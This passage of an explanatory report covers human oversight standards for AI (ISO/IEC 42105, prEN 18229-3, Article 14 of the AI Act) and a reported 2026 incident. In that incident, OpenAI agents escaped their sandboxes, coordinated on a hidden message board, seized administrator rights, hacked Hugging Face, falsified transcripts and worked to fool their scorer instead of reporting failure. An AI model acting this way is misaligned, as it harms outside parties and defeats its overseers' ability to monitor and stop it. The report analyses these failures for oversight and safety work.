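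Tests take longer when errors are rare. To estimate a hit rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs about 100 wrong outputs. If the system errs in 2% of cases, this takes 5,000 outputs, or 250 hours of reviewing at three minutes each.

Planting extra errors makes the test shorter but changes what it measures. In the example of the doctor tested with planted errors, 10% of the proposals were wrong. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who adjusts to the error rate would catch 46% of the errors in that test, but 17% in normal work where 2% of outputs are wrong. A tester who also records false alarms can calculate d′, which measures the reviewer's skill and is the same in both settings. To learn how many errors people will catch in normal work, the tester still has to observe their threshold there.

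Some requirements are hard to test with either method. Researchers can score a performance test only if they know which outputs were wrong, but definitions of fairness conflict, so there may be no agreed answer. It is also hard to measure whether someone "properly" understands a system's limitations. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards. They expect the uncertainty to affect small firms most, which may have no compliance department and may decide not to use AI at all.

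They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would keep costs down, but it would miss overseers who clearly pass the checklist yet still let errors through. An alternative is to use performance tests wherever an undetected error could injure someone or deprive them of their liberty, and checklists elsewhere. Regulators could also let hospitals that use the same software share one large experiment, with each running a smaller check on its own staff.

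## 2023 to 2026: the standards written on human oversight itself

Langer and colleagues warned that, without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee that wrote TS 8200, is preparing ISO/IEC 42105, which offers guidance on human oversight to organisations worldwide. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has drafted prEN 18229-3 for companies that must comply with Article 14 of the AI Act.

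### ISO/IEC 42105

ISO/IEC's draft *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) covers human control and monitoring of AI systems, which the drafters call human oversight. It applies to all types of organisation and to the whole life of a system, and it "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200".

The ISO/IEC project began in August 2023, eight months before TS 8200 came out. The committee draft went to ballot in December 2024, and on 24 November 2025 national bodies began a 12-week vote on the Draft International Standard (DIS). In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, still listed the standard as under development. By then the project had taken almost three years, longer than TS 8200, which skipped the DIS vote. Anyone can read the scope, but the recommendations are in the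 draft, which costs at least €74.40 in Germany.

TS 8200 leaves room for further guidance on human oversight. It allows the controller to be a program, whereas 42105 is about people. 42105 also applies throughout a system's life, while the TS 8200 clause on design and implementation has no heading for operation or retirement. For the hospital cart, TS 8200 covers whether there is a key switch and which state the cart enters when someone turns it. Guidance on human oversight could also cover who carries the key at night, how many carts one dispatcher should watch, and what staff need to relearn after a software update.

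42105 contains only recommendations, so a company may depart from them and an auditor has no requirement to check. TS 8200 has a clause of requirements, even though it is the more provisional type of document and 42105 is on course to become a full International Standard. The recommendations could have some force if, for example, a hospital wrote them into a purchase contract, but TS 8200 would still not require a human controller.

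ISO/IEC 42105 would also not give a presumption of conformity with Article 14, since it is not a harmonised standard. The European Commission has already decided that another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, could not support the AI Act's rule on quality management. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, it cited "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what they aim to achieve. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be good or bad for the organisation, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Advice based on the ISO definition could help a bank avoid bad loans without protecting the applicants it wrongly turns down.

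An international standard can enter the European system if CEN and CENELEC adopt it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) gives the example of ISO/IEC 24970 on logging. SC 42 leads that project, and CEN and CENELEC are developing the standard in parallel. They expect it to support the Act's record-keeping rules if the Commission approves. JTC 21, however, wrote its own text for human oversight.

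### One framework becomes several parts

JTC 21 started with a single framework for trustworthy AI. Work began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards body. A working draft went to national experts that November, with four weeks for comments, as one of its contributors noted in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). Human oversight then moved three times:

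| Date | Where human oversight was |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | In a single draft on trustworthiness |
| February 2026 | In Part 1, together with logging and transparency |
| March 2026 | In Part 3, together with transparency |
| July 2026 | In Part 3, by itself |

The March entry comes from *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue page from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. By July, Part 1 covered only logging and Part 2 only transparency. Accuracy, which the old Part 2 covered along with robustness, is now in Part 4.

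None of the catalogues gives a reason for the split. The Commission's review of February 2025 may have contributed. About a dozen officials read all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Splitting a standard also lets the committee send out each part when it is ready. Logging went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and human oversight about two months later. A failed vote on one need not delay the other.

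The disadvantage is that a provider has more documents to combine. Part 1 relies on three other standards, on quality management, logging and risk management, which were all still drafts when Part 1 went to enquiry. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) contains a long sample of Part 1.

### The contents list and Article 14

DIN publishes the contents list of prEN 18229-3 free of charge and sells the draft from €105.20. The list shows which subjects the drafters chose and roughly how many pages each takes up. The requirements themselves are in the paid text, as is the official table that matches the clauses to the Act. Judging by the headings alone, the match looks like this:

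| Article 14 | Headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 2: preventing or minimising risks | 5.2 Risk-management integration |
| Paragraph 3: measures by provider and deployer | 5.3 Measure categories; 5.4 Deployer-implemented measures |
| Paragraph 4(a): understanding and monitoring the system | 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring; 5.6.2 Training material |
| Paragraph 4(b): awareness of automation bias | 5.5 Automation bias and human factors |
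| Paragraph 4(c): interpreting the output | 5.6 Interpretation of outputs |
| Paragraph 4(d): disregarding, overriding or reversing the output | 5.7.2 Disregard; 5.7.3 Override; 5.7.4 Reverse |
| Paragraph 4(e): halting in a safe state | 5.7.5 Safe state transition |
| Paragraph 5: two people confirm a biometric match | 5.8 Remote biometric identification |

Paragraph 4(d) also covers the decision not to use the system in a particular situation, and the draft has no separate heading for this. Some of the draft's headings cover subjects that Article 14 does not mention, such as reaction time, overload and tests for automation bias.

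### Reaction time and overload

The risk management clause first covers identifying risk scenarios, then the "reaction timeframe", which is presumably the time people have to prevent harm once something goes wrong.

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The system wrongly gives a low rank to a patient who needs help within 20 minutes. If the drive takes 8 minutes and a dispatcher needs 2 minutes to review a call, 10 minutes remain for noticing the mistake:

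```
time to notice = 20 − 8 − 2 = 10 minutes
```

Someone therefore has to review the low-ranked calls at least every 10 minutes. A provider that did this calculation for each risk scenario would know which scenarios a person can handle and could include the review interval in the instructions.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to intervene. A short circuit on a high-voltage power line, for example, has to be disconnected in about a tenth of a second. The draft covers such cases under the heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". People can still set limits beforehand and review events afterwards, but someone must decide when a provider may claim the exception. The word "technical" suggests that the exception is narrow. On that reading, an ambulance service that found a second dispatcher too expensive would not qualify, because a person could do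 the job in time. If the clause also accepted cost as a reason, many providers could avoid real-time oversight.

The next heading is "Overload and conflict". On an ordinary night the ambulance service might get 20 low-ranked calls an hour, which take one dispatcher 40 minutes to review. In a storm it might get 60 an hour, which would take two hours to review. An arrangement that passes a test on an ordinary night can therefore fail in a storm, when mistakes are most likely to matter. "Conflict" could mean several things, such as two dispatchers changing the same ranking, or one dispatcher having to answer new calls while checking old ones.

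The reaction timeframe, the selection of measures and the infeasibility cases all start on the same page of the draft, so the rules on each must be short and probably leave the calculation to the provider.

### Three kinds of measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. In the ambulance service they might work as follows:

- **Continuous monitoring:** a dispatcher watches the rankings as the system produces them.
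- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the system calls a dispatcher when a condition holds, for example when the same person rings twice.
- **Retrospective review:** a supervisor goes through past rankings the next day.

Continuous monitoring gives a person the best chance of preventing harm, but Bainbridge objected that people cannot keep watching a source where little happens. Alerts avoid this problem, but they catch only the failures that their designers foresaw. A system that raises an alert only when its confidence is low will raise none when it is confident and wrong.

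Reviewing calls afterwards can reveal a pattern, but it comes too late for the patient. Reviewing a sample works much better as a check on the system than as protection for the people it ranks. Suppose the system gives a low rank to 1,000 calls in a month and 20 of those rankings are mistakes. A supervisor who reviews 100 of the calls at random, and always recognises a mistake, has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. On average she finds two, and nobody reviews the other 18.

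Retrospective review also has a reaction timeframe, because some decisions can be corrected only for a limited time after they are made. If an employer fills a job three weeks after the application deadline, a weekly review of rejected applications can put someone back on the shortlist, but a monthly review often comes too late.

AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, recommends prior approval of each output as the usual arrangement, but this is not one of the three categories. The drafters may have included it under continuous monitoring. If they left it out, a Spanish company could follow the European standard and still fall short of AESIA's advice.

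### What the provider can leave to the deployer

Griesel and Matschak worried that Article 14 gives the provider too much freedom in choosing oversight measures, including those it leaves to the deployer. Clause 5.4 of the draft sets conditions for deployer measures and includes a subclause titled "Limitations on residual risk". Judging by its title, the subclause limits how much risk the provider may leave for the deployer's staff to handle. Machinery designers have long followed a similar principle. They remove a hazard by design if they can, then guard against it, and rely on user warnings only for the risk that remains.

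A strict limit would address part of Green's criticism that oversight rules let flawed systems onto the market with a person assigned to oversee them. If the limit were loose, costs would move from the vendor to the hospital or employer that has to staff the system.

Another subclause covers notifications that the deployer implements. For example, a hospital might send an AI system's alarms through its own pagers. The provider then no longer controls how fast an alarm arrives, although its calculation of the reaction timeframe depends on that speed.

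The standard can do less about the deployer's organisation. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but the deployer's duties are in Article 26. The Commission will also assess the finished text against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. So the standard can require the provider to supply training material, for which the draft has a heading, but it can hardly set the number of trained people a hospital puts on a night shift. In the experiments on human oversight, much depended on organisational matters such as time, workload and what employees were paid for.

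### Testing for automation bias

The draft has one subclause on awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 requires. It also has a subclause on testing for that bias, which goes further than the Act. An on-screen warning would satisfy a duty of awareness, but only a test can show whether people still accept wrong outputs after reading it.

Both subclauses and the next one, on interpreting outputs, start on page 21. All of clause 5.5 therefore takes up less than a page, which is hardly enough for a full test procedure with the number of participants, the proportion of planted errors and a minimum score. The standard may refer to another document for these or leave them to the provider.

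The Commission's checklist creates a further difficulty, because tests in a harmonised standard should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. An engineer can repeat a brake test on the same machine and expect nearly the same result, but the result of an automation bias test depends on who takes part, how tired they are and how many errors they expect. The provider also has to run the test before selling the system, usually with people who do not work for the eventual customer. The drafters could make the test more reproducible by fixing the tasks and the error rate and requiring many participants, but this would make it more expensive for small providers. They could instead require the provider only to run a test and record the result, which would be easy to verify but would allow a provider to sell a system whose users had missed most of the errors.

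### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

Article 14 lists these powers without defining them. In ordinary usage, the differences are easy to see in the ambulance service:

| Power | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|
| Disregard | She ignores the system's ranking and decides for herself. |
| Override | She replaces a low rank with a high one before anyone acts on it. |
| Reverse | She calls back an ambulance that has already left because of the ranking. |
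| Safe state transition | She stops the ranking, and staff go back to sorting calls by hand. |

The draft treats all of them as "intervention functions" of the product. This is surprising for the first one, because a person can disregard advice without any software, but it fits the Commission's preference for requirements on product design. If the dispatcher has to press a button to dismiss a ranking, the system can also log the dismissal for an auditor. However, the extra work could discourage people from disagreeing.

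Reversal is often only partly possible. The dispatcher can redirect the ambulance, but the patient has still lost the minutes it spent driving the wrong way. A provider could reduce the problem by delaying an output's effect, for example by waiting a week before sending rejection letters to job applicants. A delay would not help in an ambulance service, where the system has to act quickly.

What counts as a safe state depends largely on how the drafters define harm. In TS 8200, ISO/IEC did not regard a wrongly refused loan as necessarily unsafe. Part 1 of the European series defines harm as damage to people's health "or interference with fundamental rights", whether or not the person is aware of it. Under this definition, a system that refuses loans because of the applicants' sex causes harm even if every component works. Part 3 probably uses the same definition, because the parts belong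 together. If so, a state in which the system continues to discriminate would not be safe.

### Two people and a face match

Clause 5.8 covers remote biometric identification in more than two pages, about the same length as retrospective review. Its first subclause is titled "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software itself would withhold a match until two people have confirmed it. This would build Article 14(5)'s rule for the deployer into the product, so that a stadium guard, for example, could not skip the second check.

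Some authorities are exempt from the two-person rule, so a provider selling the same product to a stadium and a police force would presumably need a setting that turns off the two-person check, and the stadium should not be able to access it.

Another heading is "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". One such mechanism would be to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, so that the second cannot simply agree with it. This removes one cause of shared mistakes, though a blurred photograph could still mislead both reviewers.

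The draft also sets competency requirements for reviewers. These fit the Commission's checklist less well because they apply to the deployer's staff, not to the product. The draft may present them as information the provider must give. Part 1, on logging, has a matching subclause on the people involved in the review, so an investigator could later identify who had confirmed a wrong match.

### The enquiry and the timetable

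In Germany, the public enquiry on prEN 18229-3 closed on 7 October 2026. After that date, DIN's project page still listed only the draft and gave no result. The outcome depends on the votes of national standards bodies as well as on the comments. BSI, the British body, let people read the draft and comment on it online, and its page *AI trustworthiness framework* shows four comments. That count is a poor guide to the total, because it comes from one country's page and people could also comment by email.

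The draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry vote in January 2026. Too few national bodies approved it, whether counted individually or weighted by population, and the committee received 1,288 comments. It discussed them over five days in London in March and published the standard in July. *Horizon Scanner*, the newsletter of the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reported on 2 December 2026 that the Commission had cited the standard in the Official Journal. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but its presumption of conformity covers only the quality management duty in Article 17, not the human oversight requirements.

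From the end of that enquiry, publication took about six months and citation at most ten. At the same pace, JTC 21 would publish the human oversight standard in April 2027 and the Commission would cite it by August, four months before the duty starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. Other estimates differ:

- CEN and CENELEC, whose standards were already overdue, adopted measures to deliver them by the end of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a summary of their announcement. One measure allows a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote.
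- WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) expects the remaining standards by early 2027.
- CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 for Part 1, a year after its enquiry began. The same interval would put Part 3 at the end of July 2027.

Four months is a short time to redesign a system, test it on people and write the documentation. Companies can start from the draft, but the text may change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that they also cannot count on another postponement, because lawmakers set fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are published.

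If the standard is late, a provider can still make its own case that it complies. The Commission said in February 2026 that it could issue guidance in the meantime. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", its own rules to replace a missing or inadequate standard. The Commission was not planning any at that time, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

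### Who writes the text

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the EU's AI standards are developed. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, announced an inquiry that September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

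The complaint rests on the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to the toy safety standards and on the 2016 James Elliott case, in which the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the drafting of standards should be open too. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, to make consultants name the clients they represent, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It argues that a few large companies dominate the work.

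Outsiders can currently learn little about the drafting work at CEN and CENELEC. Under the two organizations' rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate on them. Under a code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting should not reveal who else took part or those people's employers. Even the committee's internal platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert.

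The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations responsible for the drafting, while it monitors their work and assesses the result. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They advise on the law but do not write the text. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the Court's ruling on access does not cover it, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

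The legal distinction between a draft and a cited standard is reasonable, but it has an awkward consequence. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law. The public would therefore gain a right to read the human oversight standard only after the enquiry, when comments could no longer change the text.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Its objection was that those rules would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This objection does not apply to publishing affiliations, since experts can name their employers and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

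The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committees. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that joined the British delegation in March 2026, describes them as overwhelmingly filled with company representatives. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. ETUC's newsletter reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered and that the committee cannot guarantee the sample is representative. If all the non-respondents worked for companies, the combined share of those four groups could be as low as 38%. The "independent" experts may also include consultants with clients in the industry, who the complaint says should disclose more. A count of members also does not show who has time to attend meetings and propose wording.

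Public-interest groups have some influence. The EU funds four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group, including the one on human oversight. CEN and CENELEC say they have done more to inform the public than is usual for other standards, citing the public enquiry, a website and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

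For human oversight, the experts' affiliations matter most in clauses that divide work between providers and deployers, such as the one on residual risk. If most of the experts who drafted that clause work for providers, a hospital deploying a system would have reason to distrust a loose limit. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding, and the enquiry on prEN 18229-3 had closed seven weeks earlier.

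## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that did not stay under control

Unlike corrigibility research, the standards on controllability and human oversight assume that a system will carry out any instruction it receives and can execute. An incident relevant to that assumption occurred in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's servers while taking a test.

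### A design property and a disposition

ISO/IEC treat the execution of instructions as something a designer builds by giving the system control points, connecting them to functions that change its state, and testing the result. They treat the controller as external to the AI, so the AI's own goals play no role in the model.

Corrigibility depends on those goals. Developers cannot add it as a separate part, because in a trained model it comes from whatever the training rewarded. Testers see only how the model behaves in the situations they try. Some language models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, as Thorstad accepts, but this does not establish how often they would do so in use.

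A system can be uncontrollable without resisting control, as when a dispatcher cannot stop a hospital cart because its radio is dead. Conversely, an agent that would switch off its own monitoring if it could is still controllable as long as its sandbox, a closed software environment, contains it.

But a sandbox is a less dependable barrier than the cart's brake unit. The cart's neural network cannot rewire the brake, whereas an agent that writes and runs code can look for flaws in the software that confines it. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold the next, so testers have to repeat the test for each more capable model.

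### Does "cannot" include "does not"?

ISO and IEC call an unsafe system out of control if it "cannot" receive or execute feasible instructions. Suppose a company tells an agent to stop deleting files. The agent receives the message and is able to stop, but it carries on because its goal is to free up disk space. Read literally, the definition excludes this case because the agent could have stopped.

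There is an argument for a broader reading. The controller knows only that the system did not change state after her instruction, and she often cannot tell whether the message got lost or the model disregarded it. For a program, there is also little difference between "cannot" and "does not". A model that disregards an instruction once will do so every time if its parameters and input stay the same and its output involves no random choice, which makes it as unresponsive as a machine with a broken receiver.

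The remedy still depends on why the agent did not stop. If the cause is a fault, a designer can add a second, independent channel, and testers can count failures. If the model disregards instructions because of its goal, a second message to the same model is unlikely to help, and someone has to bypass it, for example by ending the process it runs in. A long run of successful stops would also mislead testers if none of them had interfered with the agent's goal.

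ISO/IEC's note on the causes, which lists "system defection", does not settle the question. Defection means desertion in ordinary English and failing to cooperate in game theory, so the phrase could describe a system that turns against its controller. ISO/IEC also define "failure" in the same document and could have used that word for a fault. But a fault is the likelier meaning, because the other causes listed are technical, the free text does not discuss systems whose goals conflict with their controllers', and "defection" is an easy slip for "defect". The meaning matters little because the list is explicitly incomplete, and the word "cannot" is what excludes a refusal.

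If the committee replaced "cannot" with "does not", the definition would include refusals, but it would then need a time limit. A driverless car that takes ten seconds to reach the hard shoulder after an order to stop is in some danger and has not yet carried out the order, but few people would call it out of control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. It did not know whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

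The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use a particular security flaw in a program. In a technical report that August, OpenAI said it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had run the models in sandboxes that were supposed to have no direct internet access. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent accounted for most of the activity.

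Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

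The test's instructions allowed an agent to solve its task only by using the specified flaw. The task was not feasible for many agents, but they could always have followed the restriction by stopping and reporting failure. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents discussed the restriction at length and went to great effort to get around it. The literal definition of the out of control state misses this case.

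The attack was one of several episodes in which agents went beyond what OpenAI had allowed:

| Start (2026) | What went out of scope | Who noticed | Time until OpenAI stopped it | What failed in TS 8200 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through an internal software store, where they also left each other messages. | A team at OpenAI, around the same time | 40 days | Observation |
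| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the store. | An OpenAI monitoring tool, the next day | 9 days | Use of the span of control |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and later broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face's own detection system | 12 days | Fallback |
| 19 July | Agents running another unreleased model gained administrator rights in OpenAI's research infrastructure. | An OpenAI monitoring tool, the same day | About a day | Span of control |

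### Observation, span and fallback

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem but had not connected them. One team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and the message board. When the store broke down a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

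OpenAI already monitored some models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but mainly when its own staff used them for coding. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Some agents also expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, and developed ways to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That statement may refer to the training runs OpenAI reviewed, because the investigators found altered output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. TS 8200 requires a system to represent its states to a controller, and a record that the system can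 falsify does not do this reliably.

On 27 June OpenAI also had a working means of control, because staff could have ended the test, but the responders on duty advised that this was not necessary. Under TS 8200 a state is unsafe if its safety is uncertain. The test met that description because agents were using an unplanned channel to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The responders' advice was a failure of human oversight, much like the Waymo assistant's mistaken instruction to pass a school bus.

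The agents' activity eventually overloaded the store, which became unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store went online. The rebuilt store was in effect the fallback state, and OpenAI treated it as safe because staff had closed the known routes out. A safer fallback would have been to keep the tests switched off until someone understood what the agents had been doing.

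The span of control failed in a less familiar way, because agents with administrator rights could change a service that helped confine them. They had thus gained control over part of what TS 8200 treats as external to the AI.

The agents also directed one another, and the group responded to a controller that no person had authorised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents used commands such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work.

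Ending an agent's run also does not remove what it has made. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a program that kept fetching new commands. OpenAI had no control points there, and Hugging Face had to remove the intruders and rebuild the affected machines itself. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store and used it to regain administrator rights. Soares and colleagues' theoretical agent raises a similar problem because it has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds can be stopped.

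### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped the running ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones on 20 July. Responders shut down six programs that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and had locked away its parameters. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had missed because it had little traffic or was not on their list.

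Stopping the family took nine days from the first containment measures, although nobody reported that any copy had resisted. TS 8200 recommends checking whether designers have listed all of a system's states. A company that runs many versions of a model also needs a complete list of the copies.

OpenAI now decides separately for each kind of work whether to restart it, with monitoring, review and limits on network access. Under ISO 13850, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. OpenAI's current approach is closer to this rule than the restart on 7 July was.

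The pause also had what ISO/IEC would call a cost of control. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore had to rely on records and could not test how the model would behave with different instructions or tasks.

### Poor containment or a missing disposition?

Some security specialists see the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, stresses gaps in monitoring and governance, and warning signs OpenAI missed. Many details support this view. Agents in separate sandboxes shared one password for the software store, and a shared service gave them a way around the block on internet access. OpenAI's security lessons include long-established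 principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs.

On this view, the agents were persistent but had no hostile aim. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The other view is that a better sandbox would have hidden the problem without solving it. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined. In their reasoning, they recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. They could have declined, as at least one agent did. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes that agent calling the activity malicious and deciding not to take part.

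Training had probably strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but its interface could not do this. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's agents learned to ignore boundaries because doing so sometimes increased their reward, much as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to avoid interruptions.

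Poor security at a single firm is also a less complete explanation because similar incidents have happened at other companies. METR says Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI partly accepts both views, since in its report it draws separate lessons for security and for alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend.

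In one experiment after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This gives some support to the containment view, but it also shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the model's instructions, so the model has no stable disposition to stay within bounds. The remaining risk may not be negligible. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and it took only one agent to start the message board. OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary.

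The restart on 7 July offers some evidence for the other view. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and agents soon found others. Some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. This suggests the model had learned to look for such routes, though the rebuilt store was still weak enough to allow them.

Neither view implies that the agents would have resisted being switched off, and the tests stopped when OpenAI ended them. The incident is more relevant to the other parts of Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility, under which an agent should not deceive its programmers and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. The agents used the flaws they found instead of reporting them, and some tried to falsify their records, though they did so to fool a scorer.

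The independent investigation could not settle how the behaviour arose. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to concentrate on 7 to 13 July. Their agreement excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Another reader on LessWrong objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident, though the investigators called the cooperation an excellent precedent. OpenAI showed them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

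### Rules for stopping agents

OpenAI has since written a procedure with time limits for responding to worrying activity. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity, and the most severe alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on tools to stop all work of a particular type at once. The automatic stop resembles the minimum risk manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157, which begins when a driver does not respond to a request to take over.

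The events of 11 July give some idea of whether an hour is short enough. Hugging Face's server first returned confidential data to an agent at 04:38 UTC, and login details from it were on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. A procedure that began with that leak could have come too late to stop the agents from sharing the details. It would still have been early enough to limit the damage, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers.

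The new rule of pausing by default also makes the responder's job easier, because they only have to judge whether the alarm is clearly false. Someone woken at night cannot work out in half an hour what hundreds of agents are doing. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI. OpenAI has lowered its threshold for intervening, which makes sense if a needless pause wastes some computing time and a missed attack harms another company.

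The procedure depends on AI monitors, whose judgement may also fail. Wijk and colleagues analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. TS 8200 allows a program to supervise an AI system, but a supervisor with the same weaknesses as the system adds less protection than an independent one.

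A company can also easily change the rules it sets for itself. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. IANS's advisers say OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

Lawmakers had begun to address loss of control before the incident. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53, the AI Risk Evaluation Act that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's definition of loss of control includes cases where a model could follow an instruction but does not. ISO/IEC's wording, "cannot", appears to exclude these cases.
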